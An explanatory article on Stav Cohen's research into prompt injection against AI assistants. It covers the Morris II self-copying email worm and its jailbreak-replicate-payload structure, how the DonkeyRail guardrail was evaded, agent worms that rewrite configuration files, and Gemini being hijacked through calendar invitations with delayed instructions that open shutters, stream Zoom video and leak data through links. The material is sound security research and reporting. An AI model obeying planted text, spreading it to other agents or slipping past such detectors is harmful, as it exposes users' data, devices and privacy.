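# Stav Cohen on AI worms and prompt injection against AI assistants

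## Who Stav Cohen is and how prompt injection works

Stav Cohen is a security researcher who studies attacks on AI assistants, which use a language model to answer users and can read their email, calendars or files. He is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel and works at Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents (language models that take actions through tools, such as sending an email or opening a web page). His attacks rely on prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes what an AI system does when the system reads it. He and his colleagues built Morris II, a prompt that copied itself among test email assistants. They also hijacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations and found weaknesses in AI browsers and in networks where agents exchange messages.

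### From Cornell Tech to Zenity

According to his website, Cohen was an intern at Cornell Tech in New York from August to November 2023, studying the security of multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. The research that became the Morris II worm began there, according to the American Technion Society's *A New Cyberattack Is Worming Its Way In* (2024). It came out in March 2024 as Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). Ben Nassi was then at Cornell Tech and Ron Bitton at the software company Intuit. Nassi had moved to Tel Aviv University and the Technion by the time of the Gemini study, Nassi, Cohen and Yair's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). He and Cohen wrote it with Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach.

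Cohen's doctorate is about what he calls cyber-physical-human systems, in which software, machinery and human operators work together. His usual example is a smart water network, and his publications include a simulator for cyberattacks on water systems. He wants to know whether AI agents can safely help the operators of such systems notice anomalies and make decisions in real time. That depends a good deal on whether an outsider can steer the agent, which connects his doctorate to his work on prompt injection.

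Cohen's website gives September 2026 as the start date of his job at Zenity, which must be a mistake. Zenity Labs, the company's research blog, lists posts by him from 8 October 2025 onward, and *Stav Cohen*, his profile in the staff directory The Org, gives the start date as September 2025.

The date matters because Zenity sells security for AI agents and gains when agents look unsafe. In August 2026 the company raised $125 million to secure agents while they run, as Dina reported in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (2026), and CTech puts its total funding at $185 million. The worm and the Gemini study both predate Cohen's arrival, although Yair's employer also sells security. The browser and network findings are Zenity's own, so confirmation from the affected vendors matters most for those. The evidence for the underlying weakness does not depend on companies that sell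 security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security problems in language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel.

### One context for everything

Before each answer, the software around a model assembles the text the model will work from, called the context. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection research. The system prompt, s, is the developer's standing instructions; u is the user's message; and d is everything else, including retrieved documents, tool results, web pages and saved memories. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

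AI companies set out this ranking in their documents. The developer's prompt outranks the user's message, and a web page or an incoming email has no authority. Models learn the ranking in training, but nothing in an ordinary model enforces it. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can wrap an email in markers that label it as untrusted, which helps, but the markers are only more text for the model to weigh. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

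In a harmless example, Maya asks her assistant to summarise the morning's four emails. In one of them, a bakery confirms a delivery time and then asks any AI summarising the email to mention at the end how good the lemon cake is. The software places the system prompt, Maya's request and all four emails in one context. The assistant's summary lists two meetings, an invoice and the delivery at ten, then ends by praising the lemon cake. Maya did not ask for that remark and may think it is part of the assistant's normal service. The bakery needed only her email address to do this, and did not have to crash a program or steal a password.

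The model might also have left the cake out. Its output involves chance, so Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's problem as a search for the text x that maximises a probability:

Pr[the response meets the attacker's objective, given that x is in the context]

Most attempts fail. The two authors collected entries from public prompt injection competitions, and in two of the competitions only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. This low rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker may be able to try again just by sending another email.

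### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The bakery's line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone other than the user hid in material the assistant reads. If Maya typed something to override the developer's system prompt, that would be a direct injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the user was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks in which the user is the victim, testing them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built around GPT-4. They found that text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser even when the text was invisible to human visitors. An attacker could leave such text on a page for an assistant to fetch, or email it to a chosen person.

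The same paper describes the idea of the worm, in which an email program that both reads and sends messages could pass an injected prompt from one user to the next. A year later, Cohen and colleagues cited that discussion and added a working version and measurements of how well it spread.

Indirect injection also lets an attacker reach many users at once. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, including Nassi, note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that a direct attacker has to target each system in turn, whereas one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

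A jailbreak is text that gets a model to follow instructions its developer trained it to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the two defeat different protections. The lemon cake line needs no jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse to praise cake. A user who persuades a model with no system prompt to write something forbidden has jailbroken it without injecting anything, since there was no other party's instruction to override.

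Specialists disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak as a type of direct attack, but its account of indirect injection includes jailbreaks that arrive in a retrieved document. Damianakis and Psounis treat the two as partly overlapping categories. Brodt and colleagues treat them as successive steps, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context and a jailbreak then overcomes the model's refusal, if there is one. This last view is the most useful for following Cohen's work. The worm email carried a jailbreak inside an indirect injection. But an injected request for something the assistant does every day may need no jailbreak, and training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it.

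### How retrieval brings old text back

Maya's four emails fit easily into a context. Ten years of her correspondence might not, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means looking up stored documents similar to the request and adding them to the context. It works like this:

1. The software turns each stored document into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
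2. It turns the new request into a vector in the same way and ranks the documents by closeness. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖), where q stands for the request and v for a document.
3. It copies the top k documents into the context alongside the request.

For their tests, Cohen and colleagues wrote an email program that automatically saved every message sent or received to a database. Anyone who could email the user could therefore write to the database. Whenever the program drafted a reply, it fetched the k most relevant emails from the database as background.

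The formula in the second step depends only on similarity, and it has no term for who wrote a document or whether the user trusts them. The bakery's message could sit unread in the store for weeks and then enter the context when Maya asks for help planning a birthday party, with its request about the lemon cake intact. An attacker has a reason to make a message resemble many future requests if they want it to be retrieved often.

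### Data treated as code

Cohen's first paper places prompt injection in an older family of attacks, in which the attacker supplies data and the machine executes it. In an SQL injection, a website builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types fragments of the query language SQL can make the database run them. In a buffer overflow, a program reserves a fixed stretch of memory for input, and input that is too long spills into memory that controls what the program does next.

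Cohen and colleagues apply the comparison to prompts. In their sense, an ordinary prompt is code that makes a model output data. The prompt in Morris II makes the model output code, because the output includes a copy of the prompt for the next assistant to read. This makes it a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one system to the next. Nassi and colleagues use a broader term, promptware, for any prompt built to behave like malicious software.

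The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of prompt injection well, but it is much less useful for finding a fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. If an email to Maya contains "Please confirm by Friday", the assistant should report the request if she wants a summary, but act on it if she has asked the assistant to handle her mail.

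There is a mathematical version of the point. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who looks at a model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

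where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time. From this and two further steps the authors prove that no defence working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. For the deeper layers, where each word's representation also reflects the words around it, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, so it does not rule out a model that training has made very hard to fool. It does not cover systems in which a separate program outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

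Cohen's comparison with SQL injection may also understate the danger. Brodt and colleagues observe that an SQL injection mostly damages the database, while an injected prompt can affect anything the application has permission to access. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy is itself dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a complete fix. He would rather they think of a "confused deputy", a trusted component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to design for the worst an attacker could do with the model's tools, and to avoid using the model where that would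 be intolerable.

It is harder to measure how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Incident counts are probably too low, because a victim like Maya has little reason to suspect that a sentence in her summary came from someone else.

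## Morris II: a self-copying prompt among email assistants

Morris II is an email whose text makes an AI assistant copy that text into the emails it writes. Other people's assistants can then read those emails and do the same. Cohen and colleagues call such text a self-replicating prompt. They named Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. They ran the main experiments on their own email program because a test on a real product might have released the worm.

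### The versions

In March 2024 the paper was called *ComPromptMized*, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. Its text worm relied on RAG to bring the attacker's email back into the context. Its image worm hid the prompt in a picture and targeted assistants that use the model's output to decide what to do with an email, so manipulating that output could make the assistant forward the message. The researchers tested the worms on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and the open model LLaVA, aiming to send spam and leak personal data.

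In September 2024 the same three authors published a related paper on attacks against RAG. Part of it covers stealing data from a single application. According to *RAG Worm Jailbreak*, an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's database, combining a jailbreak with text aimed at particular stored documents could make an application return those documents in full. The rest of the paper develops the email worm.

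Cohen and colleagues dropped the images from the January 2025 version of the worm paper and measured the text worm in detail. Later that year they published a revised paper at CCS, a leading computer security conference, in which they renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that it spread much faster.

### How the prompt copies itself

The prompt has three parts. The first, j, is a jailbreak that gets the model to follow the rest. The second, r, is an instruction to repeat the whole prompt in the output. The third, m, is a malicious task, such as collecting private details from the other emails in the context. Cohen and colleagues define a self-replicating prompt as one for which

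G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here G is the model, ‖ means "followed by", pre and suf are any harmless text before and after, and p₂ is the result of the malicious task. Because j, r and m appear on both sides of the arrow, the next assistant to read the output gets the same instructions as the last one. Many different texts could fill each part, so a filter can't rely on matching one known wording.

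Suppose an attacker sends such an email to Maya. Her assistant stores it, then retrieves it into the model's context when she asks for a draft to Tom, a supplier. The model writes a normal message, then adds a copy of the prompt and a list of phone numbers from Maya's other emails. When the message is sent, Tom's assistant saves it, which puts the worm in his store too.

The attacker does not need to know which model Maya's assistant uses or how it searches her mail. The design fails because the assistant stores mail from strangers alongside everything else and puts the model's output into new messages without checking where the text came from.

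### The Enron experiment

For the January 2025 tests, Cohen and colleagues used emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. They picked 20 employees at random, took 50 sent and 50 received emails from each, and added the worm to each mailbox. Then they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. A third were new emails based on a subject line, a third expanded a short text, and a third were replies.

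Retrieval depended heavily on how the worm email began. When the program fetched 70% of the mailbox, it picked up the worm 77.1% of the time if the email opened with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with a general greeting. A program that fetches 70% of a mailbox picks up the average email 70% of the time, so even the Enron opening made the worm only slightly easier to retrieve than ordinary mail. Retrieval also depended on the software that turns emails into vectors. When the program fetched 60% of the mailbox, it found the worm 57.1% of the time using Google's software and 19.9% using a small open alternative.

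A draft counted as a full success only if the program retrieved the worm and the model copied the prompt word for word and leaked at least one private item. The copying requirement is strict, since a slightly altered prompt might work just as well. With 20 emails in the context, about 20% of the replies and expanded texts were full successes. Emails written from a subject line succeeded less often, because the subject lines rarely mentioned Enron and so didn't resemble the worm's opening.

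The 20% figure is probably due largely to the small mailboxes. Each held about a hundred emails, so a program that fetched 20 of them would include the average email a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, the same program would fetch the average email once in 500 requests. An attacker would then need a message that is fetched far more often than ordinary mail, and the Enron results suggest that a well-chosen opening paragraph may not be enough. The attack would be easier against an assistant that favours recent messages.

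If the 20% rate held, an infected assistant that drafts ten emails a day to ten different people would reach two new assistants a day, or only one if half of the recipients had no such assistant. Cohen and colleagues report in the conference paper that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how many emails the user sends. At a 20% success rate, 20 infections would take 100 emails, or between 33 and 100 a day. The later figure therefore implies users who send a lot of email, several recipients per email, or a higher success rate than in January.

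Cohen and colleagues separately tested whether the prompt survives repeated copying. They arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each chain, using each output as the next employee's incoming email. The model copied the prompt and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. The researchers put the worm into the context at every hop, so these figures don't account for the chance that retrieval misses it.

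The four models tested differed in how reliably they passed the worm on. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it on about 100% of the time through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had dropped to 64% by the last hop. A model that follows instructions better may be more likely to pass the worm on, but four models are too few to show a pattern.

The stolen data was less reliable than the copying. In a test where the worm collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were false when the context held ten emails, and 37% when it held a hundred. Gemini 1.5 Flash often made up a full address from a name in a thread.

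### How much the experiment proves

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of a later worm, describes the Morris II tests as toy sandboxes with simplified assistants. That is fair for the January 2025 version of the Morris II paper, in which Cohen and colleagues attacked a program they had written themselves. It is less fair to the conference version, for which they list a demonstration of the full attack on Gemini Workspace, Google's office suite. But the detailed measurements come from the purpose-built program and 2024 models, and newer models may behave differently.

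The worm is also easy to see. Maya's message to Tom would contain a block of strange instructions and a list of phone numbers. She would probably notice these if she read the message before sending it. Cohen and colleagues accept this and say an attacker could make the instructions invisible, but the leaked data would still show.

This weakens the description of Morris II as zero-click, meaning that it needs no action by the victim beyond the assistant's normal processing. Storage and retrieval happen without a click, but sending may require one. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) distinguishes assistants that draft an email for the user's approval from those that send it themselves. Only the second kind would spread the worm without a user reviewing the email first.

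The stolen data doesn't reach the attacker either. The prompt can change an email's contents, but the software determines who receives it, so Maya's phone numbers go to Tom. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim of such a leak as embarrassing people. This limit doesn't matter for spam, propaganda and links to fraudulent websites, because the attacker wants other people to receive them. A worm that carried advertising might also be harder to notice than one that printed a list of secrets.

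### Virtual Donkey and DonkeyRail

Cohen and colleagues also built a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks or flags its inputs, outputs or actions. They named it Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It relies on a worm having to copy itself, which should make an infected draft closely resemble one of the emails in the context.

The guardrail compares the draft with each of those emails using three standard measures of text overlap. BLEU counts matching runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR also counts near matches. A small classifier uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user. The guardrail doesn't need a second language model, so it runs quickly and uses little compute.

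On the Enron data, Virtual Donkey caught every worm but wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts, or about one in 66. Someone who drafts ten emails a day would see roughly one false warning a week. Real worms would be rare, so nearly every warning would be false, and users might learn to ignore the warnings.

Detection remained strong when the authors changed the jailbreak or the malicious task. It was weaker on a different collection of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. There the area under the curve, the chance that an infected draft scores higher than a harmless one, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the measures used. The authors did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the guardrail and writes the prompt to avoid it.

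They also considered other defences, such as having an assistant store mail only from approved senders, though it would then have less material to draw on. This restriction would stop the attacker's first email but do less against later hops, because Tom receives the worm from Maya, whom he knows.

Cohen and colleagues reported similar results from their own tests of DonkeyRail, their public successor to Virtual Donkey. It caught every worm with 1.7% false positives and added at most 38.3 milliseconds of delay. Charles Xiao (2026) then tested DonkeyRail differently in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checking whether a prompt still worked on later assistants, however much its wording had changed.

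In Xiao's test, a planted email contained instructions for an assistant to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. The sum was harmless, but the user had not asked for it. Each assistant in a chain of three received a new ticket number, so it could not get the right answer by copying the previous assistant's answer. Xiao counted the first assistant's output as a successful propagation if both later assistants did the sum.

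With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the prompt propagated successfully in 19 of 72 chains, and DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19. DonkeyRail also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Nearly all these false alarms occurred when the user had asked the assistant to quote an email or reuse a template, which produces a close copy. It flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements, which fits the low false-positive rate in the original tests. Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved quotation or templates, probably a much higher share than in most people's email, so 70 in 192 is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in everyday use.

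Xiao raised the threshold until DonkeyRail flagged none of a separate set of legitimate replies. At that setting, DonkeyRail caught only 1 of the 19 working propagations and still flagged 15 of the 192 test replies. Xiao had also fixed the wording of the attacks in advance, without checking how DonkeyRail scored them, so an attacker who could test against the detector might do better.

The original evaluation could not have revealed this weakness. Xiao found that the test data labelled a draft as infected if it contained a particular phrase from the worm, so the evaluation only tested whether the detector could recognise copied text. Xiao also found that DonkeyRail's code miscalculated some error rates, but correcting them barely changes the main classifier's false-positive rate at the standard threshold, which falls from 2.2% to 1.9%.

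In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol, run with more reasoning than Luna, never did the planted sum in 72 chains. Xiao put the planted email directly into the context each time, so failed retrieval can't explain the result. But the test used one simple task and a fixed set of attacks, so it does not show that Sol would resist a prompt written specifically for it.

### Later worms

In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated a self-replicating prompt in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden text made Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the hidden instructions into the finished file. The prompt spread only when someone used Copilot with an infected document, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called it the first hidden-text attack he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

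Two of the objections to Morris II don't apply to Måløy's result, because the product was real and the user could not see the instructions. The problem is also hard to patch. Microsoft blocked the exact wording and later upgraded the model, but Måløy's reworded prompt worked on the newer model the next day.

AgentWorm, which Zhang and colleagues first called *ClawWorm*, targets agents instead of email assistants. The researchers tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. Every time an OpenClaw agent starts, it loads a configuration file as trusted instructions, and it can also edit that file. The worm gets the agent to add the attacker's instructions to the file, and these make the agent pass the worm to other agents in shared chats. AgentWorm is therefore in the agent's context from the start of every session, whereas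 Morris II returns only when a search retrieves it.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% for the five models they tested. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the worm on. The worm travelled up to five hops, the most the researchers tried. It went furthest when agents recommended an infected add-on, which stays the same however many agents share it. The instructions became vaguer when each agent had to write them out again, and those chains averaged three hops.

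The authors estimate the speed of an outbreak by multiplying the success rate by the number of other agents each one contacts in a round. With five contacts, the most compliant model gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per round and the most resistant gives 2. The outbreak grows at first if this number is above 1, but the five contacts are an assumption. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. None of the public configurations the authors examined had the necessary controls switched on.

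In May 2026 Mingming Zha of Indiana University Bloomington and XiaoFeng Wang of Nanyang Technological University described worms that persist in agents' memory files and spread from one agent platform to another. Yanjiang (2026) summarises the study in *The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Assistant's Memory*. According to Xiao, Zha and Wang designed their prompts to keep working after an agent had summarised or paraphrased them, a change that a text-overlap guardrail is likely to miss. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers described a different kind of worm, which uses a language model to write its own exploits for each target instead of hijacking an assistant that the victim already uses.

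AI companies have since studied the problem themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered self-replicating injections in simulated agents (reported in Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The agents copied the injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

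Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied text that spreads through the prompt files agents keep between sessions. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). Such a warning is easy to add and worth using, although an attacker could try to write text that gets past it.

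None of these studies reports a self-replicating prompt spreading among assistants used by the public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, and notes that nobody had observed it on public email systems. In August 2026, the security commentator Daniel Miessler still described an outbreak as a future event in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*. In his scenario, attackers already have lists of targets and are waiting for more people to connect AI to their email and messages.

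## Hijacking Gemini with a calendar invitation

The Morris II worm made assistants write text. Its creators, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, next studied programs that act on what a model writes, in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (2024). A year later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair published attacks on Google's Gemini. In one, a meeting invitation made Gemini open the windows of an apartment.

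### From test programs to a Google product

Cohen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks become a concern when a program uses the model's output to decide what to do next. For plain chatbots, they accept the common reasons for not worrying: people can usually find forbidden information on the web, and nobody gains much by getting a chatbot to insult them. In the programs they studied, the model receives a request and a list of tools and writes a plan, which the program then carries out.

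Their first target was an email assistant that drafted a reply, checked whether the draft was safe to send, and rewrote it if not. The attacker's email got the model to bring American politics into every draft. The check rejected the draft, the rewrite brought up politics again, and the program repeated this loop indefinitely, with each call to the model costing money. The attacker has to know the program's steps in advance, and a cap on the number of calls would stop the attack, as the authors point out.

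The second target was a shop's chatbot, which turned customers' requests into database commands. The attacker, a customer who knew nothing about how the chatbot worked, left the model to find out what it could damage. The model replied with a command to cut every price by 10%. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first attack in which the prompt did its own reconnaissance. However, the model wrongly listed credit card numbers and medical records among the data it could reach, when the database had only tables of products and basic account details. The price cut was possible because the chatbot had permission to change prices, which it didn't need for answering customers.

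In the 2025 study, Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts to attack Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. A sceptic could blame the programs in the earlier work, because Cohen and colleagues had built both themselves, but that objection is much harder to make about Google's products.

### Why separating the agents failed

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A general model called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans the task and calls other agents for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Home. On Android phones, a Utilities agent can also open apps and web pages.

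Google had put two barriers between these agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent. Each agent also kept its context private and passed only its output back to the orchestrator.

The attack came through that output. Suppose a stranger sends Maya an invitation with instructions in its title, and she asks Gemini what she has on this week. The calendar agent returns a list of her events, as it should, including the stranger's title. The instructions are now in the context of the orchestrator, the only component that can start any of the agents.

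Nothing happens yet, because the planted instructions are to act after Maya sends an ordinary message, such as a thank-you. When she does, the orchestrator plans its response with the stranger's instructions already in the conversation.

Some assistants settle their plan before an agent reads any outside material, so that the material can't add new steps. Brodt and colleagues explain that a delayed instruction gets around this defence by taking effect only in the next round of planning. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier used the same trick to plant false memories in Gemini.

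Private contexts therefore gave little protection, since the planted text was part of the answer Maya had asked for. Nassi and colleagues suggest restricting the orchestrator instead, so that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant would have to ask the user before starting another agent or app.

### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort their attacks by how far the planted text reaches.

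| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text changes Gemini's answers during one session | Google Assistant reads abuse aloud |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini saves the text and uses it in later sessions | Gemini keeps repeating disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Gemini deletes a calendar event |
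| Automatic agent invocation | The orchestrator starts a different agent | Google Home opens the windows |
| Automatic app invocation | The Utilities agent opens another app on the phone | Zoom streams video of the user |

It is a little unclear whether Gemini opened the windows or only raised their shutters. The authors write that it opened the windows, and they rate the danger to safety as severe because a burglar could climb in. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), smart shutters over four windows of a Tel Aviv apartment rolled up. Raised shutters let people see inside, but a burglar could not necessarily climb in.

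In the Zoom attack, Gemini opened a link to the attacker's meeting, and the Zoom app then streamed the user's video. This gave the attacker the permissions of the apps on the phone as well as Gemini's. The attack worked only on Android, where Gemini could launch other apps.

The same weakness let an attacker steal data. Gemini opened a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and the attacker's server recorded the address. An attack sent by email leaked the subject line of one of the user's messages in the same way. Just opening a page also revealed the phone's IP address and therefore its rough location.

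Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios and write that they demonstrated all of them, but for three they offer an argument and no new demonstration:

- **Phishing.** They had shown Gemini recommending a crowdfunding page, and they reason that a link to a fraudulent page would work equally well.
- **Disinformation.** They rely on Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory.
- **The worm.** They reason that an attack able to leak email could also collect the victim's contacts and use them to send out further copies. This goes well beyond the leaked subject line, and it would depend on the attacker's own server, whereas Morris II relied on assistants to copy the prompt.

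On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list nine outcomes, none of them among these three.

The other scenarios have videos, which are good evidence that the attacks worked on a real product, but the authors give no success rates. The Morris II paper is stronger in this respect, despite its artificial setting, because its authors measured how often the attack failed.

### Scoring the risk

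To judge how serious the attacks were, Nassi and colleagues adapted a cybersecurity standard that carmakers use. Each threat gets an impact rating, which is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. It also gets a likelihood score, the average of six factors rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. They scored most of the threats as follows, first without defences and then with the defences they recommend.

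| Factor | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
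| **Average** | **15 ÷ 6 = 2.5** | **7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17** |

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". A matrix then combines likelihood with impact. Video streaming has a critical impact, so it is a critical risk without defences and a medium one with them.

"Very likely" here means that an attacker would find the attack easy to attempt. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeys the planted text, so an attack that worked once in a hundred tries would score the same as one that worked every time.

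The authors filled in the second column by judgement, without building the defended system and attacking it. The result is also very close to the boundary. If an attacker needed three weeks to prepare instead of several months, that factor would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". The Zoom stream, the opened windows and the stolen emails would then return to high risk.

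Two of the recommended defences are also puzzling. The authors propose that agents should share only their output with the orchestrator, and that only the orchestrator should start other agents, but by their own account Gemini already worked like this when they attacked it. The authors' other proposals seem more likely to help, such as running a request twice, with and without the outside data, and asking the user for confirmation if the two runs would lead to different actions.

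The main result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The text lists ten of the 14 threats at that level, which is 71%. The 73% probably comes from the paper's table, which lists the calendar and email versions of video streaming separately, giving 11 out of 15. The difference is trivial, and the result is fairly robust to the likelihood scores. With one point less on any factor, the same ten threats would still rate as high or worse. The result depends much more on the impact ratings. For instance, leaking emails counts as critical, although the demonstration leaked only a subject line.

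### Five stages out of seven

Nassi rated the attack again in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, this time with Brodt, Feldman and Schneier. The paper builds on Cohen's work, but he is not an author. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack to help defenders see where they could interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues use seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and the final action.

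They find five of the seven stages in the invitation attack. It gets in through the invitation, persists because the invitation stays in the calendar, moves from one agent or app to another, and ends by operating a device or spying on the user. The remaining stage of the five is privilege escalation, which they attribute to the delayed instruction. The attack has no reconnaissance, since the attacker chose the action beforehand, and no command and control, since the attacker can't send it new orders later.

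It is debatable whether the attack involved privilege escalation. Cohen and coauthors equate that stage with jailbreaking, but Gemini opens the windows whenever its user asks, so there was probably no refusal to overcome. The delay instead got past a restriction in how Gemini plans its work.

Of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, nine reached five stages and none reached more. Morris II is also among the nine. The number of stages is a reasonable guide to how elaborate attacks have become but a poor measure of harm, since an attack on a coding assistant can take over a computer in fewer stages than the Gemini attack needed to raise shutters in Tel Aviv.

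### How easily the attack reaches someone

The invitation does nothing until the user asks Gemini about their calendar, and most of the demonstrations then needed another message. Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack because it relies on something the victim already does several times a day. The name seems fair for people who check their schedule through Gemini. Someone who opens the calendar directly is safe from this version and would probably notice a paragraph of instructions in a meeting title.

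A more serious objection is that stricter calendar settings would keep a stranger's invitation out. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The authors reply that most people probably keep the default, though they have no survey to support this. They also point to Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could put people off choosing it.

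They also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows. A jealous spouse or prying boss is already a known sender, and might want to track the victim's location or watch them through their phone. The calendar settings are worth changing, but they don't stop attacks sent by email, which Nassi and colleagues used to start the Zoom stream and leak the subject line.

### Google's defences and later attacks

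Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences, and the researchers presented the work publicly that August. By then Google had introduced three main changes:

- Gemini asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, including controlling devices and working across apps.
- It removes suspicious links, which makes it harder to send data out in a web address.
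- Classifiers look for planted instructions and filter them out.

The confirmations address the windows and the Zoom stream most directly, because they apply even if the model has already accepted the instructions. They still depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. Brodt and colleagues classify confirmation as reducing the risk rather than preventing the attack, because people make mistakes when approving actions.

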